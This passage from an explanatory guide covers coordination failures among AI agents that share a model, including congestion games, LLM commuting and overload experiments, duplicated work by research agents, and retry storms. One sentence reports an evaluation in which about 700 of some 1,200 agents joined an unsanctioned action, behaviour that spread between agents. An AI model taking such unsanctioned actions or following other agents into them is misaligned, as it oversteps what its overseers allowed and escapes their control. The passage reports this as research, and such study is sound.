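Choosing a file format doesn't require any of this. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that if a game has a pair of actions where neither player gains by switching alone, programs that always take those actions form a program equilibrium without reading each other's code. "Always use CSV" is such a program, and copies with different users can both follow it.

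For the stock reports, the owners would have to disclose their prompts and let each other verify that those prompts are the ones in use. Shared weights would then help, because each agent could run the model on the other's prompt to simulate what it would do. But the simulated agent would simulate the first one in turn, without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) builds on Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 solution, in which each program cooperates immediately with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent. At a probability of 0.1, the chain of simulations ends after about ten levels on average. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead uses a language model to interpret what the other program's code means, so that harmless differences need not prevent cooperation. However, an interpretation can be wrong, and proving anything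 about a large neural network's output may be impossible.

An agent may still have good reason to cooperate even if it can only estimate how likely its counterpart is to do the same. Suppose it thinks its counterpart will read its prompt correctly and be honest too with probability q, and will otherwise exaggerate. Honesty earns 2q on average and exaggeration earns 1, so honesty is the better choice if q is above one half. Knowing that both sides use the same model might raise q a little, but q depends mostly on what the counterpart can see and what its owner told it to do.

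### When the convention is a bad one

Agents can all agree on a convention that serves nobody well. The naming games reward a match on any word equally, so agents have no incentive to choose a better or fairer one. ScienceAlert gives the example of collaborating coding agents that could keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the code. Each agent has a sensible reason to follow the others, since a program with two competing functions is harder to maintain, and that reason becomes stronger as more agents use the same function.

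Removing whatever started a bad convention may not end it. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up by De Marzo and colleagues, not yet peer-reviewed, in which a few stubborn agents converted a simulated population to a position its members did not individually favor. The population kept that position after the stubborn agents were removed. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined one unsanctioned action. This shows that behavior can spread from agent to agent and that copies do not all act alike.

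Testing a single agent would miss most of these problems, and so would testing one group of fixed size. The method used by Flint and colleagues makes a wider test practical. With two options and a memory of five games, there are only 1,365 possible memories, so a builder can record the model's probability of choosing each option once for every memory, then simulate populations of any size. Adding a minority of agents that always make the same choice gives an estimate of how many it would take to overturn the result. The number of memories grows quickly with more options or free-form messages, so in those cases the builder has to sample histories from actual use. If the simulated population settles on a bad option, the simplest remedy is to specify a better one in the system prompt and run the simulation again.

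## Predicting crowding when agents need to spread out

The habits that lead two agents to the same file format work against them when they choose a road, a delivery slot or a server, because each option is worth less the more agents choose it. Crowding occurs when many agents choose the same one anyway. Game theorists call such situations congestion games. Robert Rosenthal introduced them in 1973 and proved that each has at least one stable outcome, in which no player gains by switching alone. With two identical roads, that outcome is an even split, but players who choose at the same time without talking may not reach it.

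The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the best-known example of a crowding problem in 1994. The regulars at El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, each decide whether to go on Thursday, when there is Irish music. Those who go enjoy it if fewer than 60 percent of the regulars turn up, and otherwise wish they had stayed at home. They all decide at once, knowing only how full the bar was in earlier weeks.

Suppose a newspaper forecasts what percentage of people will go to a bar, and everyone believes the forecast and goes only if it is below 60 percent. Any forecast below 60 percent fills the bar and any other forecast empties it, so no forecast can come true. This happens because everyone has the same sharp threshold. If each person instead went with a probability of 1 minus the forecast, a forecast of 50 percent would come true. A public forecast can therefore be right if people choose partly at random,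 or if their thresholds differ.

Arthur's simulated customers had different methods for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the past month", and each used whichever method had worked best recently. Attendance fluctuated around 60 percent. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) credits the variety of methods with keeping attendance from getting stuck in wasteful cycles.

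Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified the problem in 1997 with the minority game, in which an odd number of players choose between two sides and those on the less popular side win. A strategy is a table that lists a choice for every possible recent history. If players remember which side won the last two rounds, there are four histories and 2⁴ = 16 possible tables. When 101 players draw their tables at random, many are offset by others who follow the opposite table. But if all 101 are agents that share a model and always react to the same history in the same way, they have, in effect, a single table, so they all choose the same side and lose.

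### Four broadcasts on two roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested how a broadcast changes crowding among language-model agents. Fifty agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini without extended reasoning, commuted for 60 days on two identical roads. A road used by n of the N commuters takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. If a share p takes the first road, the average trip takes:

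p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)[20 + 80(1 − p)] = 60 + 160(p − ½)²

The average trip takes 60 minutes if the agents split evenly between the two roads, and 100 minutes if they all take the same one. If each of the 50 agents chooses by a fair coin flip, the expected average is 60.8 minutes, because random splits are rarely exactly even.

Each agent's prompt contained the rules, the roads the agent had taken and its travel times over the past five days, and the day's broadcast. It also included an instruction to consider how other drivers might react. There were ten runs for each of the four broadcasts.

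| Broadcast | Chose the road that was quieter yesterday | Changed roads each day | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 99% | 96 min |
| Yesterday's travel times | 69% | 66% | 71 min |
| Tip naming the quieter road | 54% | 71% | 64 min |
| Tip plus a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 4% | 7% | 95 min |

*Fifty agents on GPT-5.4 mini, from Ezaki and colleagues.*

Without a broadcast, the agents moved away from each traffic jam at the same time. In one run, they split 29:21 between the two roads one day and 2:48 the next, and from then on nearly all of them moved back and forth between the roads together.

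The warning that agents would rush to the quiet road caused almost as much delay, for the opposite reason. About 96 percent of the agents stayed on one road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it. At a 47:3 split, an agent on the crowded road needs 95.2 minutes, but would need only 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes if it alone switched. In matching runs with 20 agents, the few that did reach the quiet road almost always went back the next day, despite the short trip. When the experimenters extended the runs to 100 days, none of the ten populations of 50 agents escaped the jam.

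### Separating a wrong average from correlated swings

Two different faults can lengthen the average trip. Let f be the share of agents that choose yesterday's quieter road, and f̄ its average over the days of a run. Ezaki and colleagues show that:

Average trip = 60 + 160[(f̄ − ½)² + Var(f)]

With the warning, nearly all the excess comes from the first term, because f̄ is 0.04 and hardly varies. Running one agent many times would reveal this fault.

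With the plain tip, the average share of 0.54 adds only 0.4 minutes, while the second term, day-to-day variation, adds about 4. If the agents were independent and had the same average share, variation would add only 0.8 minutes. Under the variance formula for correlated agents, this difference corresponds to an action correlation r of about 0.09. Even the best of the four broadcasts therefore left some correlation between the agents, although this added little delay with only two roads and a gentle penalty for crowding.

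### Changing who hears what

Warning only some of the agents spreads them out better than warning them all. About 70 percent of agents that see yesterday's travel times choose the quieter road, compared with 4 percent of those that get the warning. If a share x of the agents gets the warning, the rest see the times, and both groups keep choosing at these rates, the share of all agents on the quieter road is about 0.70 − 0.66x, which is about half when x = 0.3.

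The tests roughly confirmed this. With 50 agents, the average trip was shortest, at 63.5 minutes, when 12 agents were warned, and it was 64.6 minutes when 19 were warned. That is about as good as giving everyone the plain tip, but worse than coin flips. Assigning agents to options or mixing models may work better than giving agents different inputs.

An operator can't end a jam immediately by withdrawing the message that caused it. When the experimenters replaced the warning with travel times on day 31, 96 to 100 percent of the agents moved to the road that had been nearly empty, and trips that day averaged 94 to 100 minutes. The swings then shrank, and trips averaged 67 to 74 minutes over days 36 to 50.

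More information didn't reliably help either. Adding yesterday's travel times to the plain tip lengthened the average trip from 64 to 80 minutes, while adding them to the warning shortened it from 95 to 86. Rewording the warning could also change the average. A more emphatic version raised it to almost 100 minutes, one paraphrase left it at 95, and another lowered it to 83, so an operator has to test the exact text it plans to send.

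### Other models and longer reasoning

Ezaki and colleagues repeated the last two broadcasts with other models and settings, five runs each.

| Model and setting | Tip | Tip plus warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65.2 min | 94.0 min |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 66.9 min | 70.0 min |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 min | 74.7 min |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 min | 88.0 min |
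| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 min | 83.3 min |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 min | 78.4 min |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning (default) | 92.4 min | 89.5 min |

*Average trip with 50 agents that share one model.*

The warning lengthened trips in every row but the last, where agents on GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, already avoided the quiet road after the plain tip. Claude and Gemini agents also avoided it, though less completely, so the tip that worked well for GPT-5.4 mini worked badly for them.

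Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering removed most of the harm the warning caused, but reasoning made GPT-6 Luna do much worse. This may be because reasoning one step ahead ("the others will switch, so I'll stay") helps only if few other agents do the same. The experiment can't test this explanation because the models' provider doesn't disclose their reasoning. Operators can't assume that agents will spread out better if they use a newer model or reason for longer.

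### People in the same game

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people, who played in twelve groups of 20 for 40 rounds and earned a bonus for short trips. Their trips averaged 62.0 minutes when they saw the previous day's travel times and 61.8 minutes with the tip and warning, about the same as the 62.0 minutes expected from coin flips. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 and 96 minutes in the same two conditions.

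Some people usually took the quieter road and others usually avoided it, and these habits lasted through the session. The correlation between a person's tendency in the first half and in the second was 0.73 in the travel-time condition and 0.81 in the warning condition. Across each group, the habits roughly cancelled out. Agents had far fewer opposing habits to cancel out. Under the warning, 98 of 100 agents took the quieter road less than a tenth of the time, compared with 11 of 120 people.

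This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a model. Unlike the people's instructions, the agents' prompt included a direction to think about how others would react, which may encourage avoidance. The people also played for money.

In another 24 groups, all of which received the tip and warning, agents filled 5, 10 or 15 of the 20 seats.

| Agents among 20 players | Average trip, all | People | Agents |
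|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 min | 61.3 min | 61.2 min |
| 10 | 61.9 min | 57.2 min | 66.5 min |
| 15 | 71.0 min | 43.5 min | 80.2 min |

*Mixed groups, from Ezaki and colleagues.*

If 15 agents all take one road, five people help the group most by taking the other. The agents then need 80 minutes and the people 40, for an average of 70. The actual groups came close to this. With 15 agents, the share of people on the quiet road rose from 62 percent in the first rounds to 95 percent in the last ten. People didn't need to know how many agents were in their group. In groups that were one-quarter agents, they guessed on average that 63 percent were agents.

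People can keep a shared resource usable by moving out of the agents' way, but the agents' users may then suffer from the crowding. In the game, 129 of the 240 people averaged less than 60 minutes, but no agent did.

The trend across the mixed groups is less certain than its p-value of 0.004 suggests. The calculation treated eight sets of groups as independent, although some shared recruitment sessions. The experimenters also filled the groups with the most people first, so people in groups with more agents tended to arrive later. Still, every group with 15 agents was more unbalanced than every group with 5 or 10.

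### Overload with three or four agents

Mori and Johnson used a version of El Farol in which agents request a unit of a limited resource. An agent gains a point if it requests a unit and demand stays within capacity, or if it holds back and demand exceeds capacity. Otherwise it loses a point. With four agents and two units, larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds. Smaller models from the same three companies did so in 53.8 percent. Four agents that each decided by flipping a coin would overload it in 31.25 percent of rounds on average.

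Too much demand would explain the overloads just as well as Mori and Johnson's suggestion that similar reasoning synchronized the agents. Independent agents would overload the resource as often as the larger models did if each requested it with probability 0.74, and as often as the smaller models did if that probability were 0.64. Mori and Johnson's measure of correlation also gives little support for synchronization. They report it for runs in which three agents had the same assigned personality, and those agents' actions were no more correlated than the coin-flip control's.

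The coin-flip baseline also measures the agents against a goal they weren't given, since their instructions were to maximize their own points. Suppose each of the three other agents requests with probability p. An agent that requests wins if at most one of the others does, and an agent that holds back wins if all three request. These chances are equal at p ≈ 0.65. If every agent requests at that rate, none can gain by changing its own behavior, yet the resource overloads in 57 percent of rounds. The smaller models' overload rates were close to this figure, so their overloads may reflect the scoring rule more than poor reasoning.

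The assigned personalities had a larger effect than model size. With three agents and one unit, the overload rate is 25.9 percent if each agent requests the unit at random with probability 1/3. The rate was 25 percent for agents told to be cautious, 70 percent for contrarians, 81 percent for trend-followers and 89 percent for optimists. The comparison between large and small models doesn't control for personality or for how the experimenters added randomness. Mori and Johnson acknowledge this, and they give no confidence intervals. The evidence that more capable models do worse is therefore weak, and the road experiment also shows no consistent direction.

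### Larger groups and other kinds of feedback

Tests with ten and twenty agents suggest that what agents see of each other affects how well the group does. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) describes ten agents on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, playing six games, including a version of El Farol. The researchers varied how many of the others' past choices each agent could see. In the El Farol game, seeing more of them tended to lower the group's total payoff. The payoff also depended on who saw whom, and the worst arrangement split the agents into two clusters with little contact between them. El Farol was the only game tested in which agents need to spread out, and the researchers used only one model, so the result needs repeating before an operator relies on it.

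Crowding was milder in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025). Twenty GPT-4o agents moved around a grid with a bar in the middle and could talk to their neighbors. The bar counted as crowded once 12 were inside. In ten runs, attendance settled slightly above 12, without the large swings seen on the roads. These agents moved one step at a time and could leave after finding the bar full, whereas commuters saw the traffic only after committing to a road. When the bar became crowded, the share of agents inside that chose to stay put at each step fell from 76.5 to 42.4 percent. But the agents in the bar had no assigned goal and often seemed to enjoy the company, so the two experiments differ in more than feedback.

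### A procedure for operators

An operator should first calculate how well the agents would do if each chose independently at random. For the two roads, the result is 60 + 40/N minutes. For a resource with capacity C, the binomial distribution gives the chance that more than C of N agents make a request.

Operators may want to keep average demand below capacity. If 1,000 agents each request one of 500 units with probability 0.5, demand exceeds capacity almost half the time, though rarely by more than about 30 units. Lowering the probability to 0.46 cuts the overload rate to about 0.5 percent but leaves 40 units idle on average. The operator should record the size of each overload as well as how often overloads occur, because an excess of one unit may need a very different response from an excess of 500.

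For some problems, random choice is a poor solution. Polenakis and colleagues describe a game in which N customers choose among N restaurants, and a customer eats only if nobody else picks the same one. When N is large, about 37 percent of customers eat if they all choose at random. Matching that baseline would not be a success, and the operator would do better to assign each agent a place.

The next step is to simulate the population at full size, with the model version, reasoning setting and prompts that the agents will use. Agents within a run affect each other, so each run counts as one observation, however many agents it contains. Simulating 50 agents for 60 days takes 2,950 model calls, because the first day's roads are chosen at random and need no calls. The same test with 30,000 agents would take 1.77 million. If that costs too much, the operator can simulate agents from recorded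 choice probabilities, as Flint and colleagues did, and check the result against direct runs. Some runs should start from a jam, to see whether the agents get out of it. Because the simulation runs in rounds, it won't reveal requests that collide within the same second.

The operator should then vary the broadcast while keeping everything else fixed. The tests should compare sending no message with sending plain numbers, a recommendation or a warning, each in several wordings and to different shares of the agents. At least one run should change the message partway through, since a correction can move the whole crowd to another option. The operator should repeat these tests whenever the model or its reasoning setting changes.

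Finally, the results should list outcomes separately for agents, people and any other group that uses the resource. An average of 71 minutes can look tolerable even if agents average 80 minutes and people 44. The results should also include a separate figure for the worst-served agents. In Mori and Johnson's experiments, about a quarter of the agents seldom made requests, and their longest waits for a unit averaged 73.5 rounds. Three of them got nothing in 100 rounds, which an operator watching only for overloads would not notice.

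## Getting agents of one model to choose differently

An operator whose tests predict crowding can leave each choice to chance, assign the options, charge more for busy ones or make the agents less alike. Adjusting the model itself isn't enough. Raising the temperature did little to vary the choices, and copies that drew from their own lists still agreed more often than they would have with truly random draws.

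| Remedy | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Private random draw outside the model | The right probability for each option | A wrong probability overloads an option every time |
| Hash of the user's identity | A stable ID and a common list of options | An unlucky option stays overfull |
| Private advice from a coordinator | Contact with every agent | Agents disobey if that pays |
| Reservations | A booking system that can refuse entry | Agents ignore claims that nobody enforces |
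| Prices that rise with load | Quick updates and agents that weigh price | All agents rush to whatever was cheap a moment ago |
| Different personas | Prompts tested on the actual task | Average demand shifts, but the agents don't spread out |
| Different models | Models that choose differently on this task | Similar training leads to similar choices |

### Random draws and hashes

The program around the model can draw a random number and use it to pick the option, so the model's biases don't affect the choice. Each agent needs a separate draw with a different seed, because 1,000 programs that start their random number generators from the same seed all get the same number.

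A builder may prefer to change the model's decision only occasionally. In some of their runs, Mori and Johnson had the program reverse an agent's final decision with a probability of 15 percent. This kept decisions more varied than sampling at a temperature of 0.7, but much of the correlation remains. If 1,000 agents all decide to make a request, about 850 still make it. Reversing each decision independently with probability ε multiplies the covariance between two agents' decisions by (1 − 2ε)², which is 0.49 at ε = 0.15. The covariance disappears only at ε = 0.5, when the model's decision has no effect.

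A hash function turns an input, such as a user's ID, into a number that looks random but is always the same for that input. The program can choose among ten delivery slots by using the last digit of that number. The agents don't have to communicate, and the operator can check any assignment later.

If 1,000 agents are spread over ten slots this way, each has a one-in-ten chance of landing in any given slot. The number in a slot averages 100, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5. If each slot has a capacity of 120, the chance that any particular slot is overfull is about 1.7 percent, but the chance that at least one of the ten is overfull is about 16 percent. Raising the capacity of every slot to 130 lowers that second chance to about 1 percent.

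A fixed hash gives each user the same slot every day, so if 125 users land in one slot, it will be overfull every day that they all order. Adding the date to the hashed input reshuffles the users daily, which also spreads the unpopular slots among them. Users can still open several accounts and order through the one with the best slot. An operator with a full list of users can avoid the randomness by assigning slots in turn, which puts exactly 100 users in each.

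### Advice that no agent gains by disobeying

A coordinator that can't force agents to follow its advice has to make following it worthwhile. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, introduced the correlated equilibrium. A coordinator draws a set of recommendations, one for each player, from a probability distribution that everyone knows, and tells each player only its own. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can raise its expected payoff by disobeying while the others obey.

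The commuting experiment had two identical roads, where a trip takes 20 + 80n/50 minutes if n of the 50 agents use the road. If the coordinator picks 25 agents at random for the first road and sends the rest to the second, every trip takes 60 minutes. An agent that disobeys becomes the 26th on the other road and needs 61.6 minutes, so no agent gains by disobeying.

This advice would work even if every agent could see all of it. In other games, the advice has to be private. Suppose two agents each send a large or a small file over a shared link. If both files are large, the link fails and both agents earn 0. If both are small, each agent earns 6. If only one is large, its sender earns 7 and the other agent earns 2. The coordinator chooses with equal probability among "both small", "only the first large" and "only the second large".

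An agent advised to send a large file knows that the other file will be small, so it earns 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. An agent advised to send a small file can't tell which advice the other received, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Obeying earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, and disobeying earns (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both agents therefore obey, and each earns 5 on average. If the coordinator broadcast its advice instead, advising both agents to send small files would fail, because either agent could then safely send a large file and earn 7.

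These calculations show which choices would be beneficial, but a language model may choose differently, as the commuting agents did when they stayed on a jammed road. Having the program carry out the coordinator's assignment directly is safer than passing it to the model as a suggestion.

### Prices and reservations

Sometimes the best split for the group requires some agents to accept a worse option. Suppose the second road is now a detour that always takes 80 minutes, while the first road works as before. If each agent picks the faster road for itself, 37 agents take the first road and need 79.2 minutes. A 38th would need 80.8, so the others take the detour. The average trip is 79.4 minutes.

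The average would fall to 68.8 minutes if only 19 agents used the first road, where each would need 50.4 minutes. A coordinator can't achieve this with advice alone, because any of the 31 agents told to take the detour could save 28 minutes by switching to the first road.

A toll can achieve this. Each driver on the first road adds 1.6 minutes to the trip of every other driver there, so the operator charges each driver the equivalent of 1.6 minutes per other driver. With 19 drivers, the toll is worth 28.8 minutes, and the trip and toll together come to 79.2 minutes, just below the 80 minutes of the detour. With a 20th driver, the total would be 82.4 minutes, so nobody switches. This assumes that all users put the same value on their time. If they don't, the users who can least afford the toll take the detour.

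Prices can also cause crowding if all agents react to the same posted price at once. The cheap slot fills up, its price jumps, and the agents all move to another one. The operator can prevent this by quoting a price for each request separately and raising it after every sale.

Reservations limit demand directly. They work if the booking system checks for space and records the booking in a single step, and if the service turns away agents without one. Voluntary claims are much weaker. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes two coding agents that built the same feature from the same starting code, then overlapped on the next feature even though one had posted a note claiming it. Even when reservations are enforced, agents may book units they never use, so bookings should expire. Agents may also all call the booking system the moment it opens, which random delays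 can prevent.

### Varying personas and models

Personas can shift demand in unexpected ways, even when they seem likely to spread agents out. When Mori and Johnson told some agents to do the opposite of what most others would do, 52 percent of these agents ended up in the most demanding group, whose members requested the resource in about 85 percent of rounds.

Using several models does not guarantee variety either. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that agents on nominally different models can still form a monoculture if the models had similar training. An operator should therefore measure how much the models agree on the actual task before paying for a second model.

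*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) tested how diversity and learning affect overload. Seven agents competed for a resource with a capacity of one to six units. They ran on six small models with 124 to 410 million parameters, and two agents shared one model. Each model received recent demand as a series of digits, and the program used the model's probabilities for the next digit to estimate the chance that demand would stay within capacity. Each agent's "disposition", a number from 0 to 1, set how far it followed this forecast or did the opposite. In some versions, agents changed their dispositions by trial and error, and in one they also formed groups with similar agents.

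When capacity was below about half the number of agents, diversity and learning made overloads more common than in the simplest baseline. Above that level, they brought overloads close to zero. Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents. Forming groups made overloads less common when the resource was scarce but more common when it was plentiful. With 15 agents, grouping lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of 40 percent and raised it by 8.9 points at 67 percent.

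Johnson labels the baseline "identical LLMs", but no language model makes its decisions. Each agent independently requests a unit with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N the number of agents. The good result under scarcity is therefore evidence for independent random choice at the right rate, not for identical reasoning. Identical models that learned from experience did worst when the resource was scarce.

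The crossover may also come more from average demand than from diversity. The starting dispositions were evenly spaced from 0 to 1. If the models' forecasts agree, the agents that follow them and those that oppose them balance out, and the average probability of a request is one half at every capacity. Seven agents that each made a request at random with probability one half would exceed a capacity of one in 94 percent of rounds, close to the 91.5 percent that Johnson reports for the agents that formed groups. They would exceed a capacity of six in less than 1 percent. The baseline, whose requests increase with capacity, overloads in 26 to 36 percent of rounds at every capacity. Agents choosing at random in this way would do worse than the baseline at a capacity of three and better at four, so they would produce the same crossover without any diversity or learning. This explanation is only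 partial, because learning changes the dispositions over time.

Johnson, who co-founded a consultancy on AI deployment, advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to run identical cheap firmware. That works only if the firmware makes each car independently request a charger with probability 2/7. Even then, more than two cars would request a charger at once in 32 percent of rounds. A booking system would prevent this.

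### Research agents that pursue the same idea

Laboratories now run many research agents in parallel, but they waste most of that effort if the agents all try the same idea. Having each agent choose at random only partly solves this. If nine agents each pick one of eleven research directions at random, they cover an average of 6.3 directions, while assigning each agent a different direction covers nine.

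Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, compared two teams of nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. Both teams looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. In one team, each agent received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the data. This team improved faster and reached 0.97. The other team soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), this second team still scored almost three times the 0.23 that two human researchers achieved. Part of the difference between the teams may be luck, because there was only one team in each condition.

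Who writes the list of directions also matters. In earlier development runs, Wen and colleagues had Claude generate a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The ideas were again skewed toward self-training, and progress was much worse. Extra rounds of sampling and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it. Starting over is unlikely to help, since *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that independent reruns converge on the same strategies and failures.

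Later evidence gives less support for assigning directions to agents. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran teams of five agents on the newer Claude Opus 4.8. Each team tried to train one fault, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), out of a small model. Giving the five agents different ideas supplied by human researchers did not improve results, and the variety of methods a team tried was unrelated to its score. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods used the same basic training approach.

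The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Chen and colleagues gave their agents specific ideas instead of vague directions. Their agents also started from a shared survey of the literature, which may have pointed them to a good method. On two faults, agents switched methods once another performed better, so at least some of the convergence was a reasonable response to evidence. When a judge model forced more novelty by rejecting ideas that were too familiar, the winning method did much better in a separate behavioral test for power seeking but worse in the one for sycophancy.

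Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of assigning work to agents. In their system, a coordinating agent reads a summary of all results and gives each worker a concrete experiment. They saved two tasks at two stages each and resumed from each saved point six times, three with assignments and three without. Removing the assignments cut average progress by 10.5 to 84.2 percent, and workers repeatedly built the same feature. The coordinator used less than 0.6 percent of the tokens, the units of text that determine most of the cost.

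Some of this benefit may have come from the assignments passing on what other workers had learned, not just from less duplication. Workers couldn't see each other's results in either version, so the test doesn't show whether a shared forum would have worked as well. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, removing the forum reduced the improvement from 23.3 to 17.1 percent of what was possible, but each condition was run only once.

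A laboratory can check for duplication by counting experiments that make the same change to the same starting point. Counting all experiments that share a broad method would overstate duplication, because two agents can use the same training method on different data and both learn something new.

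## Spreading requests over time to prevent retry storms

Agents that divide evenly among several services can still overload one of them by all calling it in the same second. Engineers call this a thundering herd, where one event triggers many clients (programs that call a service) to send requests at the same moment. The problem is much older than AI agents, and most of the existing solutions work for agents too.

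Suppose 10,000 agents lose their connection to a booking service and all try again exactly one minute later. The service receives 10,000 requests in one second. If each agent instead waits a random time up to a minute, the service receives an average of about 167 requests a second, and about 200 in the busiest second. A chart of requests per minute would show 10,000 in both cases. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* warns that aggregated figures often hide such spikes, so operators need to watch the load per second.

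### How independent machines fall into step

Requests often coincide because the machines follow the same clock. *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1994) cites network traffic that peaked on the hour and half-hour, and users who all fetched the latest weather map every hour on the hour.

A service that recovers from a failure can also synchronize its clients. In an early version of the Sprite operating system, clients checked with the file server every 30 seconds. When the server recovered, many clients followed the same recovery steps with the same time limits, which substantially delayed recovery.

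An expiring cache has a similar effect. A cache holds a copy of a result so that the server doesn't have to compute it again. Suppose agents read a cached price list 200 times a second, and rebuilding the list takes three seconds. When the copy expires, the database receives 600 identical queries during the rebuild instead of one. To prevent this, the first request can start the rebuild while the others receive the old copy.

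Machines can synchronize even without a common event. In 1988, Floyd and Jacobson noticed this among routers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory that each sent the others a message every 120 seconds. Within hours of a restart, all the routers were sending at the same time.

In Floyd and Jacobson's model, routers fall into step because each one restarts its timer only after it has prepared its own message and dealt with any that arrived in the meantime. If router B's timer runs out while router A is still preparing a message, each router has two messages to handle, its own and the other's, so both finish at about the same time and restart their timers together. Routers in step handle more messages per cycle, so their cycle is slightly longer. Their timing therefore drifts relative to the remaining routers until it overlaps with another router's, and that router joins the group.

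The change was generally abrupt, with a single added router turning a completely unsynchronized network into a completely synchronized one. A test with a few machines may therefore not predict what a large number will do.

Agents can synchronize in a similar way. If a service stalls for ten seconds, every agent that called it during the stall receives its answer at about the same time. If each agent then waits exactly 30 minutes, they all call the service again at about the same time. Floyd and Jacobson's remedy is to draw each interval at random from 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal period, which here is 15 to 45 minutes.

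### How retries multiply a failure

A retry is a second attempt at a failed request. Amazon Builders' Library calls retries "selfish", because a client that retries takes more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. Retries do little harm when failures are rare, but if overload caused the failure, every retry makes the overload worse. A retry storm occurs when clients retry so many failed requests that the service stays overloaded.

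Suppose a request passes through three layers of software, and each layer makes up to four attempts before it reports a failure. If the database at the bottom is down, one request turns into 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 database calls. The Amazon Builders' Library gives an example where five layers making three attempts each increase the load on the database 243-fold.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal this. If each call to the database fails independently with probability f, the three layers average (1 − f⁶⁴)/(1 − f) calls per request. The average is 1.1 calls when one in ten fails, 2 when half fail, 10 when nine in ten fail, and 64 when they all fail.

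Agents can add another layer of retries. If the model repeats a failed tool call, up to four attempts in total, the 64 calls become 256. Restarting a whole task after a failure also adds calls. Suppose a task requires 20 successful calls and each attempt fails with probability 0.1. The task takes 22 calls on average if the agent retries only the failed calls, but 72 if it starts over after every failure. An agent should save its progress after each step so that it doesn't have to start over.

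### When overload outlasts its cause

Retries can keep a service overloaded after the original fault has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) sets out a framework for these "metastable" failures. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from other work cuts its capacity to 600. Clients start to retry, which raises the load to 1,400, so the service stays overloaded even after its capacity returns to 1,000.

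A queue can produce this result when the wait becomes longer than the clients' time limit. Each client then sends its request again before the server has reached the first copy. The server ends up processing requests that have already timed out, while new requests join the same long queue.

If every request arrives twice, the queue shrinks only when fewer than 500 new requests arrive each second. A service receiving 400 new requests a second would recover without help because it could handle each one twice. A quick safety check is to multiply the usual load by the maximum number of attempts and compare the result with capacity. A service whose clients make up to 64 attempts would have to run at less than 2 percent of capacity to pass. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulation and emulated services to predict more precisely when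 a service is vulnerable.

Huang and colleagues count 4 such failures among 15 major outages in a decade at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a software defect in October 2025 made DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend, unreachable for more than two and a half hours. Repeated attempts prolonged the resulting AWS outage.

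During that time, another system gradually lost its leases, the time-limited claims it uses to manage AWS's physical servers. When the database returned at 2:25 a.m., the system tried to renew the leases, but there were so many servers that the attempts timed out. The system then queued further attempts and stopped making progress, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse". At 4:14 a.m., engineers limited incoming work and began restarting some of the system's machines, which cleared the queues. The system had all its leases back by 5:28 a.m., three hours after the database recovered. AWS had no established procedure for this, and says it is building more tests of the recovery process.

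### Backoff and jitter

With exponential backoff, a client waits longer after each failure, for example 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds, up to a cap. Backoff alone leaves clients that failed together in step, because they all double the same wait. Jitter is a random delay that separates them. In the version known as full jitter, the entire wait is random:

wait = random(0, min(cap, base × 2^attempt))

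The first retry counts as attempt 0. With a base of 1 second and a cap of 20 seconds, a client waits up to 1 second before its first retry, up to 2 seconds before its second, and up to 20 seconds from the sixth onward.

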